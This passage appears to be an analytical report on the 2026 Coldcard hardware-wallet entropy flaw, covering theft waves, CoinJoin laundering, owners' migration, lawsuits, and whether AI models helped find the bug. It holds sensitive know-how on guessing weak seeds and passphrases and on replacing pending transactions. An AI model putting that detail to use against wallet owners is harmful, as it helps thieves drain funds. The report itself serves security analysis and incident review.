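For at least several days, the coins from the big waves stayed where the thieves had first gathered them. On 3 August Galaxy said that 90% of all the stolen coins, including every coin from the first three waves, had not moved. The smaller thieves moved their coins sooner, and Galaxy saw some of them pass through offshore gambling sites and services that exchange one cryptocurrency for another. Galaxy gave US federal investigators and other parties about 600 addresses that it suspected the attackers of using.

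On 4 August somebody moved 64.9 bitcoin to a new address and, 46 minutes later, into a CoinJoin, a transaction that mixes many people's coins so that outsiders can't trace whose are whose. TRM Labs identified the service as Wasabi. Bitquery noted that this pool came from small holdings, while the two largest pools, of 562 and 398 bitcoin, had not moved, and it interpreted the transfer as a rehearsal for moving the larger sums. This is speculation that assumes one group controlled all the pools, which Bitquery's own disclaimer says nobody has confirmed. A separate thief who wanted to spend the money sooner would have left the same record.

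By 7 September, 82% of the coins were still in the thieves' original addresses. Much of the recent movement came from the third wave. Its operator had swapped some bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency, on 2 September and put more through CoinJoins a few days later, starting with the largest holdings. This operator had spent 97 bitcoin in all, or 45% of the coins taken in that wave.

Galaxy and Bitquery label the waves differently, so their statements about "wave 3" can't simply be combined. If 97 bitcoin is 45% of Galaxy's third wave, the whole wave held about 216 bitcoin, spread over nearly 300 addresses. Bitquery's third wave is the single pool of 64.9 bitcoin that went into the CoinJoin in August.

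TRM Labs contrasted the slow start with the speed of TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that often begins laundering within hours or days, and suggested that the Coldcard thieves might still be working out how to move so much money. The delay doesn't indicate whether the thieves were amateurs who needed an AI model's help. Experienced thieves might also wait, since Galaxy and others were watching the addresses and bitcoin can be spent years later.

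### What the dates mean for the exploit window

The first wave came before the advisory, so whoever carried it out must have learned of the flaw some other way. To empty 1,195 addresses in 41 minutes, they must already have had a list of the addresses and their keys. Finding those keys could have taken anywhere from hours to weeks, depending on their computing power. They therefore learned of the flaw before 30 July, probably at least some days before, but the transactions don't show how much earlier it could have been.

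More detailed work on the blockchain is unlikely to show when someone discovered the weak keys. If investigators found a first-wave victim who had received their coins on 28 July, this would show that the thief had checked the public ledger after that day. But someone could have worked out the weak keys years before and kept checking which of them held money.

The earliest theft found so far may not have been the first. In Thorn's comparison period before the thefts, transactions of the kind he looked for in the fourth wave appeared about 0.3 times per block, or about 43 times a day at Bitcoin's rate of roughly 144 blocks a day. Most were presumably owners moving their own money. A thief who had emptied one Coldcard wallet a week since 2022 would not have stood out among these transactions, and the wallets' owners would probably have blamed themselves for exposing their seed words. No public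 evidence points to such thefts, but the blockchain data can't rule them out. If they happened, the interval from discovery to first theft ended before 29 July.

The suspected number of attackers grew from a handful to at least 15 within about a week of the advisory and of Block's technical analysis, which showed what to look for. Some of the later thieves may have already known of the flaw and hurried once the first thefts exposed it, but most probably learned of it from the public accounts. Those who did went from learning of the flaw to exploiting it within days, which is the best evidence in the transactions that anyone exploited it quickly. This evidence covers only the period between disclosure and repair, not the five years in which the flaw went unnoticed.

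By 3 August at least one thief had automated the work. In a podcast episode recorded that day, Galaxy's *Inside the COLDCARD Entropy Failure w/ Alex Thorn* (2026), Will Owens described baiting a bot that drained weak wallets. He got the money back by paying a higher fee than the bot before the network confirmed the bot's transaction. The episode's description says that open-source AI models helped to "operationalize" the attack, or turn knowledge of the flaw into working thefts. It cites no evidence for this. Identical fees and missing change suggest that a program sent the transactions, but the transactions cannot show whether a person or an AI model wrote the program.

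## After disclosure: repair, migration and legal claims

Owners of weak seeds had to move their money while that bot and other thieves were still active. Coinkite corrected the firmware within about a day of its first warning, but the fix only protected seeds made afterwards. Replacing an existing seed through an update would have given the device new, empty addresses and left the coins at the old ones, where anyone who guessed the old seed could take them.

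Switching to another brand of wallet didn't help anyone who typed the old seed words into it. As ThaiCERT pointed out, the risk depends on the firmware that was running when the device made the seed. *COLDCARD Disaster*, a guide from the bitcoin news site No BS Bitcoin, explained that a seed made before 29 March 2021, or imported from a sound source, is unaffected whatever firmware the device runs now. Owners therefore had to remember which version they had installed up to five years earlier. The guide told anyone who couldn't remember to assume their seed was affected.

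### How the warnings changed

Coinkite's first advisory understated the problem. The Block's *'Funds may be at risk'* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company was warning only people who had made a seed on an Mk3. Coinkite said the Mk4, Mk5 and Q were "not affected based on our early analysis", although Block's analysis of the same day covered them too.

Coinkite released corrected firmware quickly. It labels each release with a date and time, and the first corrected versions for the Mk4, Mk5 and Q are labelled 05:17 and 05:19 on 31 July. The version for the Mk2 and Mk3, whose seeds were far weaker, is labelled 12:48, so the models that Coinkite had just called safe were fixed more than seven hours before the ones it had warned about. Corrected versions for Edge, a separate release track, followed shortly after 16:00. The labels don't include a time zone, so they can't be matched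 exactly to the times of the thefts.

Bitcoin Optech had listed the newer models as affected by 31 July, and by 1 August Coinkite's advisory also named the Mk2. The false reassurance therefore lasted a day at most. Probably few people lost money because of it, since seeds from the newer models are much harder to guess, but an Mk4 owner who read only the first warning had no reason to act.

Coinkite also gave conflicting advice about how fast to move. The day after the news broke, its chief executive, known as NVK, told owners in an open letter to move their funds before reading any further, because "every hour matters". In its advisory of 1 August, Coinkite asked for "calm and care" and warned that a rushed migration could be more dangerous than the flaw. Both warnings were reasonable, because thieves were emptying Mk3 wallets by the hundred and an owner who miscopied the new seed words could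 lose everything.

### Moving the money while thieves were active

In Coinkite's procedure, the owner installs the corrected firmware, makes a new seed, checks the written backup and confirms a receiving address on the device's screen. The owner then sends a small test payment from the old wallet and, if it arrives, moves the rest.

This was harder for someone whose only device was an Mk2 or Mk3, because it could hold only one of the two wallets at a time. After making the new seed, the owner had to restore the old one to send the test payment, restore the new one to see that the money had arrived, restore the old one again to send the remainder, and restore the new one again to check the result. Any of these four restores could go wrong if the owner had written down a word incorrectly.

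Other advisers objected to two of the steps, the first of which was installing the corrected firmware. Jameson Lopp, the security researcher who had examined the early transfers, passed on reports that the update had left some devices unusable. He recommended moving the money before updating in *The Coldcard Vulnerability, Explained*, a guide from Casa, which helps customers hold bitcoin with several keys. Casa suggested making the new seed on another trusted device if the owner had one. Nobody published a count of failed updates, and Lopp claimed only a "non-zero chance" of failure. Owners with a correct written backup would not have lost their coins to a failed update, but it could have delayed them when they needed to move their money quickly.

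Casa also advised against sending a test payment from the old wallet, because it would be as exposed to theft as the main payment. Until the network confirms a payment, it waits in a public queue, where a thief who holds the same key can replace it with one that pays a higher fee and sends the coins elsewhere. Casa told owners instead to test only the receiving side and then send everything at once.

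This danger is greatest for multisig wallets. A multisig address doesn't reveal which keys control it, so a thief who has guessed some of those keys may not know the wallet exists. A payment from the address publishes the wallet's public keys, which the thief can recognise. With a single-key wallet, the thief can check a guessed seed against the address itself, so a payment gives away little. No BS Bitcoin therefore told owners of single-key wallets to send their coins in the usual way with a high fee, and multisig owners to avoid the public queue.

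Multisig owners could do this through Slipstream, a service that sends payments directly to the miners of MARA, a large bitcoin mining company. MARA opened it to the public during the emergency. But the owner has to wait until MARA's pool mines its next block, which may take longer than an ordinary payment with a high fee.

Some multisig owners didn't have to hurry. Many multisig wallets need two signatures from three keys. If a Coldcard made only one of them, a thief who guesses that key still can't spend anything, and Casa said the owner could replace it without urgency. If Coldcards made two, a thief who guesses both can spend the funds, even if the third key comes from another manufacturer. Casa recommended mixing brands for this reason. It sells such setups, but the reasoning is sound, because a fault in one company's firmware can't weaken a key made by another's.

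Migration also couldn't restore an owner's privacy. Anyone who rebuilds an old seed can list all its addresses and look up the past payments on the public ledger. No BS Bitcoin advised treating the history of every Coldcard seed made since 2021 as permanently public. That may be too pessimistic for the newer models, because thieves may never have guessed their seeds.

### What a passphrase was worth

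A passphrase is extra text that an owner can add to the seed words. The wallet combines the two to calculate its keys, so someone with only the seed gets a different set of addresses. The passphrase is separate from the PIN, which only unlocks the device.

Coinkite said that Mk3 owners who used a passphrase faced limited exposure, The Block reported on 30 July. By 1 August the company had made clear that this applied only to a "strong, unique" passphrase. It advised anyone with a short, common or reused passphrase to migrate immediately, and even those with strong ones to do so "as soon as practical".

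Casa's guide is much less reassuring. It says that people with passphrases had lost funds and cites one case, reported by the bitcoin educator BTC Sessions, in which a thief emptied an Mk3 wallet protected by a two-word passphrase. The theft took place on the afternoon of 2 August in Australia, about three days after the first wave.

Both accounts can be right, because passphrases vary widely in strength. Seed words come from a standard list of 2,048. Two words picked from it at random give about 4.2 million combinations, or 22 bits. Someone who already had the seed and could test a million passphrases a second, the round figure used earlier for seeds, would try them all in about four seconds. Six random words would take more than two million years. People tend to choose words that belong together, which shortens the search. Guessing is fast because, as Casa explains, the standard method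 of combining the passphrase with the seed needs relatively little computation.

The two-word case doesn't contradict Coinkite's later advice. Casa cites no loss from a wallet with a long, random passphrase and accepts that such a passphrase would probably protect the funds. But it doubts that many owners have one, and says that a passphrase its owner can recite from memory is probably too weak. This is a fair criticism of Coinkite's wording, which didn't define "strong" with a number, because people are poor judges of their own passwords. An owner with a two-word passphrase could easily have taken the first advisory to mean that they could wait.

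Both companies told passphrase users to migrate anyway. Coinkite has since recommended a strong passphrase for new wallets too, for any amount whose loss would seriously harm the owner.

### Reaching the owners

Coinkite couldn't warn Coldcard owners directly because, as NVK said in the open letter, the company doesn't store customer information. The letter asked anyone who knew an owner to pass the message on. The policy limits what a data thief could learn about bitcoin owners, but it left Coinkite relying on social media, news sites and customers' friends to spread the warning.

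Wallet companies whose software worked with the Coldcard were better placed to reach affected users. Nunchuk, which makes an app for multisig wallets, asks subscribers for an email address but not their identity. It contacted the most affected users by email, phone notification and a message on the app's home screen, and wrote individually to clients whose multisig wallets relied entirely on Coldcard keys.

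Nunchuk's *Navigating an Emergency* (2026) says clients moved 99% of their "potentially vulnerable" funds to safe addresses within 48 hours. By 11 August, they had moved 97% of the funds in wallets that used only Coldcard keys. Nunchuk said no subscriber had lost any bitcoin to the flaw.

These are the best public figures on how quickly owners moved, but the 99% doesn't measure completed migrations. Nunchuk first urged clients to move coins from addresses they had already spent from, where the public keys were visible, to addresses they had never used. This hid the public keys again and gave clients more time, but they still had to replace the weak keys. The percentages also measure money rather than people, so a few large clients acting quickly could produce a high figure even if many small clients did nothing.

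Nunchuk's clients weren't typical Coldcard owners. They paid for a service that could contact them, and many combined their Coldcard keys with keys from other makers, which would have made them harder to rob even without a warning. An owner who kept a single Mk3 in a drawer and didn't follow bitcoin news had neither advantage. Nunchuk noted that many of its own users log in only occasionally and don't follow the news either.

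Nobody has published a comparable figure for Coldcard owners as a whole. In late November, CoinLab was still warning that people who had not moved their funds were at risk, so an unknown number of owners remain exposed after the disclosure.

The first wave of thefts, which ended before the advisory, accounts for about 60% of the bitcoin in Galaxy's September count. Even with perfect communication, faster migration could have saved at most the other 40%, leaving aside the unconfirmed fourth wave. That is still roughly 700 bitcoin. The repair was delayed because it was hard to find owners and get them to act safely, and better tools for reading code would not have changed that.

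### New firmware and the checks on it

The July fix removed MicroPython's software generator from the firmware, as Trezor had done in its own. Coinkite also stopped shipping devices and destroyed its remaining stock that had the old firmware. The company explained that a programmed Coldcard can't receive another update until its buyer sets it up, and that some buyers might then miss the update.

On 1 August Coinkite told customers that the corrected device could generate a secure seed by itself and that dice were optional. Three weeks later it released firmware 5.6.1 for the Mk4 and Mk5 and 1.5.1Q for the Q, which required users to contribute to making the seed. The release followed a wider review of the code by outside researchers and AI models.

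Since then, anyone making a standard new seed on these models has had to add randomness in one of three ways, according to Coinkite's security status page:

- at least 65 key presses with unpredictable timing
- 50 rolls of a physical die
- 128 flips of a physical coin

The device mixes the user's coin flips, dice rolls or key presses with its own random numbers. If its generator failed again, the user's input could still protect the seed, and the generator would still protect a user who rolled badly. Fair coin flips supply exactly 128 bits, and the dice slightly more. Key presses would reach 128 bits only if the timing of each press supplied about two bits, which is harder to verify than the number of coin flips.

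According to Coinkite, a further update in September let owners view and verify how the device had mixed a seed. They can repeat the calculation for dice rolls and coin flips on an offline computer. Earlier reviewers hadn't traced where the seed came from, and these features at least address that gap. The Mk2 and Mk3 did not get them because the 31 July version was their last.

Several outsiders have checked the repair:

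| Checked by | What they did | Firmware covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny | counted readings from the hardware generator on a working device | Mk4, version 5.6.0 |
| Mike Rahel | read the source code | the first corrected version for every model |
| Mars | read the source code of the fix | the July fix |
| PortlandHODL | rebuilt the firmware, compared every byte and traced the dice calculation | Mk4 and Mk5, version 5.6.0 |
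| Keylabs | examined finished firmware files | four files |

The checks by Rahel, Mars, PortlandHODL and Shiny are good evidence that Coinkite has fixed this flaw. Rahel and Mars both found that the build now stops if it would include the wrong random number generator, as the original safeguard should have ensured. PortlandHODL's comparison links the public source code to the firmware customers install, and Shiny's test shows that a real device calls its hardware generator when it makes a seed. CoinLab reports that Keylabs, a security firm, confirmed the repair in a review dated 15 October.

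The checks are much weaker evidence about other flaws. Coinkite itself says that the first four are not a complete audit, and only one of them tested a physical device. They also covered the July versions, which lacked the compulsory user input that Coinkite added later. Everyone involved knew which mistake to look for, unlike the earlier reviewers.

Customers don't seem to have left Coinkite. In its September announcement, the company said it had Coldcards in stock again and was working to keep up with increased demand.

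### Claims against Coinkite

In the letter, NVK apologised and took "full accountability for the firmware bug", but did not commit Coinkite to repaying anyone. NVK also left the board of OpenSats, an organisation that funds open-source bitcoin projects.

CoinLab reports that by 18 November it had received 300 support tickets about losses and matched them to 242 accounts, about 0.2% of its estimated users. When it published its postmortem on 24 November, it was evaluating "all options" for helping victims but had not announced a decision on compensation. It also asked whoever held the stolen coins to return them.

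Whale Alert's *Coinkite faces class action over Coldcard wallet flaw* (2026), a news summary from a blockchain-tracking company, reported on 22 October that some customers had filed a proposed class action in Ontario against Coinkite and its founders. The suit alleges that a firmware error made recovery phrases predictable for five years, enabling thefts of more than $140 million in bitcoin, and seeks damages for the affected customers. An Ontario court has to certify a class action before it can proceed on behalf of the whole group.

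The sum may be in Canadian dollars, which would explain why it looks higher than most estimates of the theft. Mugglehead's *Hackers steal more than USD$100M in Bitcoin after Coinkite wallet flaw exposed* (2026) equated US$100 million with C$140 million in August. A rise in the price of bitcoin could also explain the difference, since The Block valued the stolen coins at US$143.9 million in September.

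The law firms WeirFoulds, of Toronto, and Edmonds Marshall McMahon, of London, wrote in *The Coldcard Exploit* that victims "may have two routes to recovery". These are probably a claim against Coinkite and an attempt to recover the coins, most of which were still in the thieves' original addresses in September.

Victims may have to prove that the Coldcard flaw caused their loss. Coinkite never held customers' coins, and it says on its status page that it does not determine the cause of individual thefts. A claimant would want to show which device and firmware made the seed, when they made it, and that no one could have copied the seed words. No BS Bitcoin therefore told victims to record these details while they remembered them and to keep the old Coldcard, which might help prove that recovered coins were theirs. Coinkite has offered each victim a written incident summary for police reports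 and insurance claims, and has said it would cooperate with any law enforcement agency that opened a case.

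## What has been said about how the flaw was found

The claim about AI depends on how the thieves learned of the flaw, though a customer can sue Coinkite for negligence without knowing that. Almost everything published on the question goes back to one sentence that Coinkite wrote on 30 July 2026, the day it learned of the error.

### From "we have to assume" to "unknown"

In its technical account, Coinkite wrote that the Coldcard's source code had always been public, "so we have to assume that someone used AI" to go through old firmware and came across the problem. Coinkite gave no other reason for assuming AI was used, and a thief could also have read the public code without it.

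Engineers often use "assume" to mean taking precautions against something, even if it is unlikely. Coinkite's sentence was sensible in that sense. But two sentences later the company treated the assumption as a fact, writing that AI "did not help us, and only helped the bad guys". In the sentence between, it reported that one of the best available models had reviewed the code a few weeks earlier and missed the bug, which hardly supports the claim that AI helped the thieves.

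Rodolfo Novak, the chief executive known as NVK, returned to the subject in a letter of apology the next day. He told other developers that the episode was "a sober reality of the new AI paradigm" and that AI-assisted review could now find hidden bugs faster than the industry's most seasoned experts. Earlier in the letter, he had written that Coinkite did not yet know the full scope of the thefts or who was behind them, and "won't speculate" until it had finished its technical evaluation. Novak did not state that AI found this bug, but most readers would probably infer it from the letter.

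Coinkite had an interest in this explanation, because missing a bug seems less negligent if only the newest AI could find it. The company may still have been sincere, since it wrote within hours of learning of the flaw and Novak accepted full responsibility for the flaw.

Coinkite's next long statement, published by 4 August, did not repeat the assumption. The company said AI reviews had missed the flaw before and after the thefts, but it urged other bitcoin projects to check their code immediately because of "these new and powerful AI models".

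CoinLab reports that Coinkite, in its postmortem of 24 November, says it does not know who the thieves are or how they found the flaw, and offers no evidence that they used AI. This deserves more weight than the July sentence because Coinkite had had almost four months to investigate, and evidence of AI would have helped its reputation. The company is still interested in the subject, however. The day after announcing the postmortem, it published a security brief subtitled "Security in the Age of AI".

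### How the claim spread

The first press reports were careful. On 31 July The Block wrote that Novak had "suggested" that AI "may have" uncovered the vulnerability. Three days later a PYMNTS headline left out both qualifications. At about the same time, WuBlockchain wrote that there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI to find or exploit the flaw. The outlets gave different weight to Coinkite's remarks, but none cited any other evidence of how the thieves found the flaw.

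Later commentators mostly acknowledged that they lacked evidence that AI had found the flaw, but still discussed AI. *Beyond the Coldcard exploit*, by analysts at the digital-asset investment company CoinShares, says there was "no public evidence" that AI had found the vulnerability. It nevertheless presents the thefts and a case from traditional finance as signs that AI is changing the economics of cybersecurity. *Bitcoin is under siege*, by the software developer dpc, also notes the lack of proof, then calls the details of the bug less important than the reaction to it.

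The most careful version comes from Irwin Mitchell, a British law firm that was offering to represent victims. Its *Coinkite Coldcard Exploit* (2026), published on 5 August, states that no evidence appears to establish how the attackers found the vulnerability. It mentions Coinkite's suggestion and the AI review that had failed, and still concludes that "the wider concern is credible". Like PYMNTS, the firm reasoned that AI makes such flaws easier to find, so work that might once have taken weeks could now go much faster.

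This is a reasonable warning about future flaws, but it also shows why the thieves may not have needed AI. If finding such a flaw by hand takes weeks, a skilled thief could easily have spent that time to steal $70 million in the first wave.

A writer can fairly use the thefts to illustrate a risk from AI as long as they admit that AI's role is unproven, but they can't also count the thefts as evidence that the risk has materialized. The case now appears in at least one list of AI incidents, where this distinction is easy to miss.

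### Why the OECD lists the case

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry on the thefts, *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft*, is about the AI that Coinkite used to check its own firmware. The entry describes the AI's failure to find the flaw as a malfunction that "directly contributed to the harm", which makes the case an "AI incident" under the monitor's rules. It lists the case under "monitoring and quality control" and doesn't mention attackers using AI.

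This at least matches the public record, where the only documented use of AI on the Coldcard code before the thefts was defensive. But "directly contributed" is too strong. The seeds were already weak when the AI review missed the error. Even if the model had found it, Coinkite would have had only a few weeks to warn owners and get them to move their money.

The OECD labels the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated and asks readers not to report them as its official view. Anyone counting AI incidents from the database will include the Coldcard thefts, but their inclusion does not support the PYMNTS headline.

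### The argument from timing

There is a better argument that AI helped find the flaw than the one Coinkite gave. The error was in public code from March 2021 but showed no outward sign. The data analyst LaurentMT told Bitcoin Magazine, for *Hunting Down the Coldcard Hacker* (2026), that an October 2020 change to MicroPython had helped hide it. The change made the software generator start from different values on different devices. Without it, LaurentMT said, someone would have noticed the bug immediately, presumably because different Coldcards would have produced the same seeds. An outsider therefore probably had to read the code to find the flaw, and for more than five years there was no known theft.

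Then AI models became much better at this kind of reading. *AI is Eating Security, BSidesSF & RSA, Claude Finds Firefox 0-days*, from the security newsletter tl;dr sec, reported that by March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities and written working attacks for two of them. In April the technology writer Dash (2026) wrote in *Y2K 2.0* that language models had found a series of flaws so serious that any one of them would recently have been the exploit of the year. The Coldcard thefts began less than four months later.

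A rough calculation shows how strongly this coincidence might suggest that AI found the flaw. About 64 months passed between the release of the flawed firmware and the thefts. If a thief working without AI was equally likely to strike in any of them, the chance of striking in the last four was 4 in 64, or about 6%. If the thief needed a model as good as those of spring 2026, the thefts had to fall in those four months. Under these assumptions, thefts in that period are 16 times as likely if AI found the flaw as if a person did.

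The ratio of 16 depends on choosing the four months after seeing when the thefts happened. Models could read code, and were improving quickly, well before 2026. If the thefts had come in the summer of 2025, people would have pointed to the models of 2025. If a thief with AI was equally likely to strike in any month of the last two years, each month has a chance of 1 in 24, against 1 in 64 for a thief without AI, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

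Even this smaller figure depends on treating the date of the theft as the date of discovery, which is unknown. A thief who found the flaw early might have waited for more people to buy Coldcards, at the risk that Coinkite would fix the error or another thief would strike first. Better AI models made both more likely, so someone who had known about the weak seeds for years might have decided in 2026 to use that knowledge before it became worthless. In that case, AI would explain the timing of the thefts but not the discovery of the flaw. There is no evidence for this explanation either, but it fits the dates just as well.

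Small thefts could also have gone unnoticed among ordinary payments in the five years before July 2026, so it is less certain than it appears that the flaw went unused during that time. Coinkite's own AI reviews failed to find the flaw, which makes it somewhat less likely that a thief found it with an AI model, at least without giving the model a good deal of guidance.

People without AI had reasons to look in the right place. Bitcoin Magazine reports that on 7 April 2021, nine days after the flawed firmware was released, a member of Coinkite's Telegram group asked whether it was wise to replace Trezor's well-tested cryptographic code with libNgU, a library by a programmer whose record looked poor. Novak dismissed the concern. The member apparently hadn't found the bug, but libNgU was the library through which the Coldcard reached the wrong generator. Thieves had also exploited guessable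 keys in other wallets years earlier, so checking how a wallet makes its seeds was not a new idea.

In October 2021 Coinkite's official Coldcard account publicly defined a "retirement attack" as one in which a wallet's makers leave a "bug" in the entropy generation and use it later. Any thief who read that post would have known that a mistake in entropy generation would be the most valuable kind to find.

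Since the thefts, some bitcoin users have taken the post as a hint that Coinkite planted the error, in which case nobody would have had to discover it, with or without AI. They also point out that libNgU's supposedly independent author signed changes with the same cryptographic key as Coinkite's chief technical officer. Bitcoin Magazine considers an inside job unlikely because someone planning a theft would hardly have signed the code with a traceable key, Coinkite's founders have kept working in public, and the thief gathered the coins in a few addresses that anyone could watch. It also cites several technical reviews, none of which found clear evidence of intent.

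The word "used" in Coinkite's sentence is also ambiguous. So many programmers worked with AI by 2026 that the thief may well have used a model for some part of the job. That alone would not support PYMNTS's claim that AI hastened the thefts, which is true only if AI revealed a flaw that the thief would otherwise have missed or found much later. A thief who already suspected the random-number generator and asked a model to trace which version the firmware called would fall somewhere between these two cases.

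The timing therefore makes it only slightly more likely that AI found the flaw. It would be stronger evidence if someone could show that the flaw was discovered in the weeks before the thefts.

### Evidence that could settle it

Police may already have a way to identify the person behind the first wave. Clay Garrett, an engineering lead at Block, wrote on 31 July that the operator had used a paid account at a well-known blockchain-data provider to look up the victims' addresses during the thefts. Bitcoin Magazine reports that the provider's logs matched the number, timing and sequence of requests that Block expected, and that Block was passing the information to the authorities. The magazine's headline names the FBI, but Garrett mentioned only "the appropriate authorities". Galaxy's Alex Thorn later said that law enforcement may know the attacker's identity.

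The logs could help establish when the thief learned of the flaw. If the same account had been looking up addresses from weak Coldcard seeds in 2024, the thief must have known of the flaw by then. But a list of address queries can't show how the thief learned which addresses to query. To find that out, investigators would probably need to trace the account to a person and seize that person's computers.

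The most useful evidence on a seized computer might be the earliest copy of the program that searched for seeds. If it dated from 2022, the models of 2026 could not have found the flaw for this thief. A copy from July 2026 would fit the AI explanation but wouldn't prove it, because a person could also have found the flaw that month. A saved conversation in which a model pointed out the wrong generator before the thief asked about it would be much stronger evidence.

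An AI company might have such a conversation in its logs. Investigators would have to connect it to the thief, since other people were giving models the Coldcard code for honest reasons, including Coinkite a few weeks before the thefts and many developers just after them. Finding nothing would not rule out AI, because no AI company would have a record if the thief ran a model on their own machine. dpc points out that attackers can do this with capable open-weight models, which anyone can download.

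A confession would be the most direct evidence of how the flaw was found, but it would need support from files or logs. A defendant might say that a model found the flaw by chance rather than admit to years of planning, while a boastful one might leave the model out. The confession would also have to come from someone who knew of the flaw before 30 July, because the thieves who joined in after Coinkite and Block described the error could explain only how they used it.

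## Tests of AI models on the Coldcard code

The Coldcard's source code is public, so anyone can test whether an AI model finds the flaw in it. Coinkite ran such tests before and after the thefts and reported only failures. Other people tried it in August, and some said a model had found the flaw in minutes. Headlines also conflicted. PYMNTS announced on 3 August that AI had collapsed the exploit window, and The Star published *Hacked Bitcoin wallet maker warns of AI failure to detect bug* (2026) on 5 August.

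### The review before the thefts

The best-documented test ran from 1 May to 26 June 2026. Coinkite's record of past security findings lists it as an "enterprise AI review" of the firmware. *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026), citing the November postmortem, reports that an independent researcher, Rob Hamilton, examined the firmware in those months with OpenAI's Cybersecurity Harness. A harness is a program that chooses what a model reads, gives it tools and collects its answers. Both sources give a total of 85 findings, so they almost certainly describe the same review. Neither names the model.

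The review rated 8 findings high, 37 medium, 20 low and 20 informational, and Coinkite checked each one by hand. Most of the high findings were false alarms, intended behaviour, known trade-offs or code that the firmware could never reach. Two led to changes. One was an edge case in a spending limit, which the review had overstated, and the other was a real way for a secret stored on the device to leak in one optional mode. The medium and low findings led to many fixes for crashes, faulty checks and display problems, none of which Coinkite classed as security vulnerabilities. Coinkite gives no overall count of false alarms.

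The review was therefore of some use, more than Coinkite first suggested. On 30 July Coinkite wrote that the model "did not find this bug or anything serious". That is hard to reconcile with a leak of stored secrets, though Coinkite may have worded it carelessly.

Coinkite lists signing, QR codes, USB, NFC and several optional features as reviewed, but not seed generation. The list may be incomplete, but if nobody directed the harness to seed generation, the model's failure to find the flaw is weak evidence about what it could have found. Coinkite has not published the instructions, the number of runs or the AI's reports, or said whether the model had the code of the borrowed libraries.

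### The tests after the thefts

By 4 August Coinkite had tried three more models: Anthropic's Claude Fable, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It reported that none of them found the flaw. It did not publish the version of the code it used, the instructions it gave the models, the number of runs or any other findings. The version matters because Coinkite had corrected the firmware on 31 July, and a model given the corrected code would have had no such flaw to find. Coinkite presumably used the old code.

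Coinkite promised a full account of its AI reviews in the postmortem. Faisal's and CoinLab's news reports on the postmortem describe only the review before the thefts.

The best-known report of success came from Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly. He said advanced models like Claude could find vulnerabilities in wallets such as the Coldcard within minutes, for as little as $2, according to Blockchain Report, a news account on the social network Nostr. He took this as a sign that some sensitive products had not had adequate AI security reviews. Blockchain Report doesn't identify the version of Claude or describe the test that produced the $2 figure.

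WuBlockchain reported similar claims from members of the bitcoin community that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had identified the faulty code path in about eight minutes and that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had done so in about twenty. Qureshi may have had the Claude Code claim in mind, since the model and the time roughly match. WuBlockchain cautioned that nobody had independently reproduced either result and that the testers had not fully disclosed the code versions, model configurations or test environments.

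The developers Bitcoin Optech described had a different task because they started from a public description of the flaw. Bitcoin Optech doesn't name the developers or the models, or say how much of the work the models did.

| Test | Model | Code supplied | Hints | Runs | False alarms | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinkite's review, May–June | unknown, in OpenAI's Cybersecurity Harness | firmware; seed generation not listed | unknown | unknown | most of the 8 high findings; no overall count | missed the flaw |
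| Coinkite's later tests | Kimi K3, Claude Fable, Codex 5.6 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | all missed it |
| Qureshi's claim | a Claude model | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | can find it in minutes, for about $2 |
| Community tests | Claude Code, GLM-5.2 | version unclear | unknown | unknown | unknown | found it in about 8 and 20 minutes |
| Developers' reproductions | unnamed frontier models | unknown | public description of the flaw | unknown | unknown | reproduced the attack |

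The results may not conflict, because the testers could have given different code and different amounts of help to models of similar ability.

### Hindsight

All the reported successes came after 30 July, when testers could already know that the flaw existed, that it affected seed generation and which function was at fault. This knowledge can influence a test even if the tester tries to be fair. Just telling a model that the code contains a vulnerability is a hint, and a tester might also ask specifically about random numbers or supply only the relevant files. A model with internet access can read Coinkite's advisory, and one given the latest code can see the fix. A tester who knows the answer can also recognise it among a model's wrong answers, end the test there and report a success.

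*Needles and haystacks* (2026), published in April by the security company Semgrep, measured how much it helps AI models to have less code to search for a flaw. Semgrep took two flaws, in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, that Anthropic had discussed when it presented its Mythos model. It gave five other models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the faulty function, which was much shorter. Each model had eight attempts at each task, and the instructions always implied that there was a vulnerability to find.

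When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 identified the flaw and the way around a safety check in all eight attempts. A person who knew the answer had removed the rest of the code for this test. When given the whole file, GPT 5.4 identified both in two attempts. Opus 4.6 never named the right function first, but it corrected itself in seven attempts.

Semgrep also says that models find these flaws reliably if someone describes precisely how they work. It concludes that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification". In the experiment, GPT 5.4 went from two successes in eight to eight in eight, which supports the claim that discovery is harder, but not that it is orders of magnitude harder. The real gap could be larger, because even the whole-file test gave the model the right file. A thief looking for a flaw in some bitcoin wallet would first have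 had to choose the Coldcard, then the right part of its code.

The significance of the eight-minute result therefore depends on what the tester gave Claude Code and what they asked it to do. The result is impressive and worrying if the tester provided the old firmware with all its libraries and made a general request for security problems. If the tester asked where the seeds' random numbers came from, the model still did useful tracing, but the tester had pointed it to a possible problem that earlier reviewers had not suspected.

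The three models' failures in Coinkite's later tests are also harder to interpret because Coinkite already knew exactly where the error was. Missing the flaw was a poor result if Coinkite had pointed them to seed generation, but less surprising if it had deliberately withheld hints to make the test fair.

### An error between components

Two of the three pieces of code involved in the error, libNgU and MicroPython, are submodules, which are separate projects that the firmware's code repository refers to but does not contain. A person can easily download the repository without them, and even an excellent model given that incomplete copy could do little more than notice that the important code was missing.

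A coding agent with all three components can trace the request for a seed from file to file until it ends. This ability alone could explain why Claude Code reportedly found the flaw when Claude Fable, from the same company, did not. Coinkite now advises other teams to test AI review on build settings and the boundaries between submodules, so it evidently considers these weak points.

The names of Coinkite's three models are less informative than they look, because results depend on the harness as well as the code. *Beyond Fable*, a comparison of models by the security consultancy SRLabs, found that a well-organised process improved every model so much that the differences between models became secondary. Gemma4, a small model, found three real problems that far larger ones had missed. When given the whole job in a single instruction, without the preparation, it produced incomplete results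 and lost track of what it had to produce.

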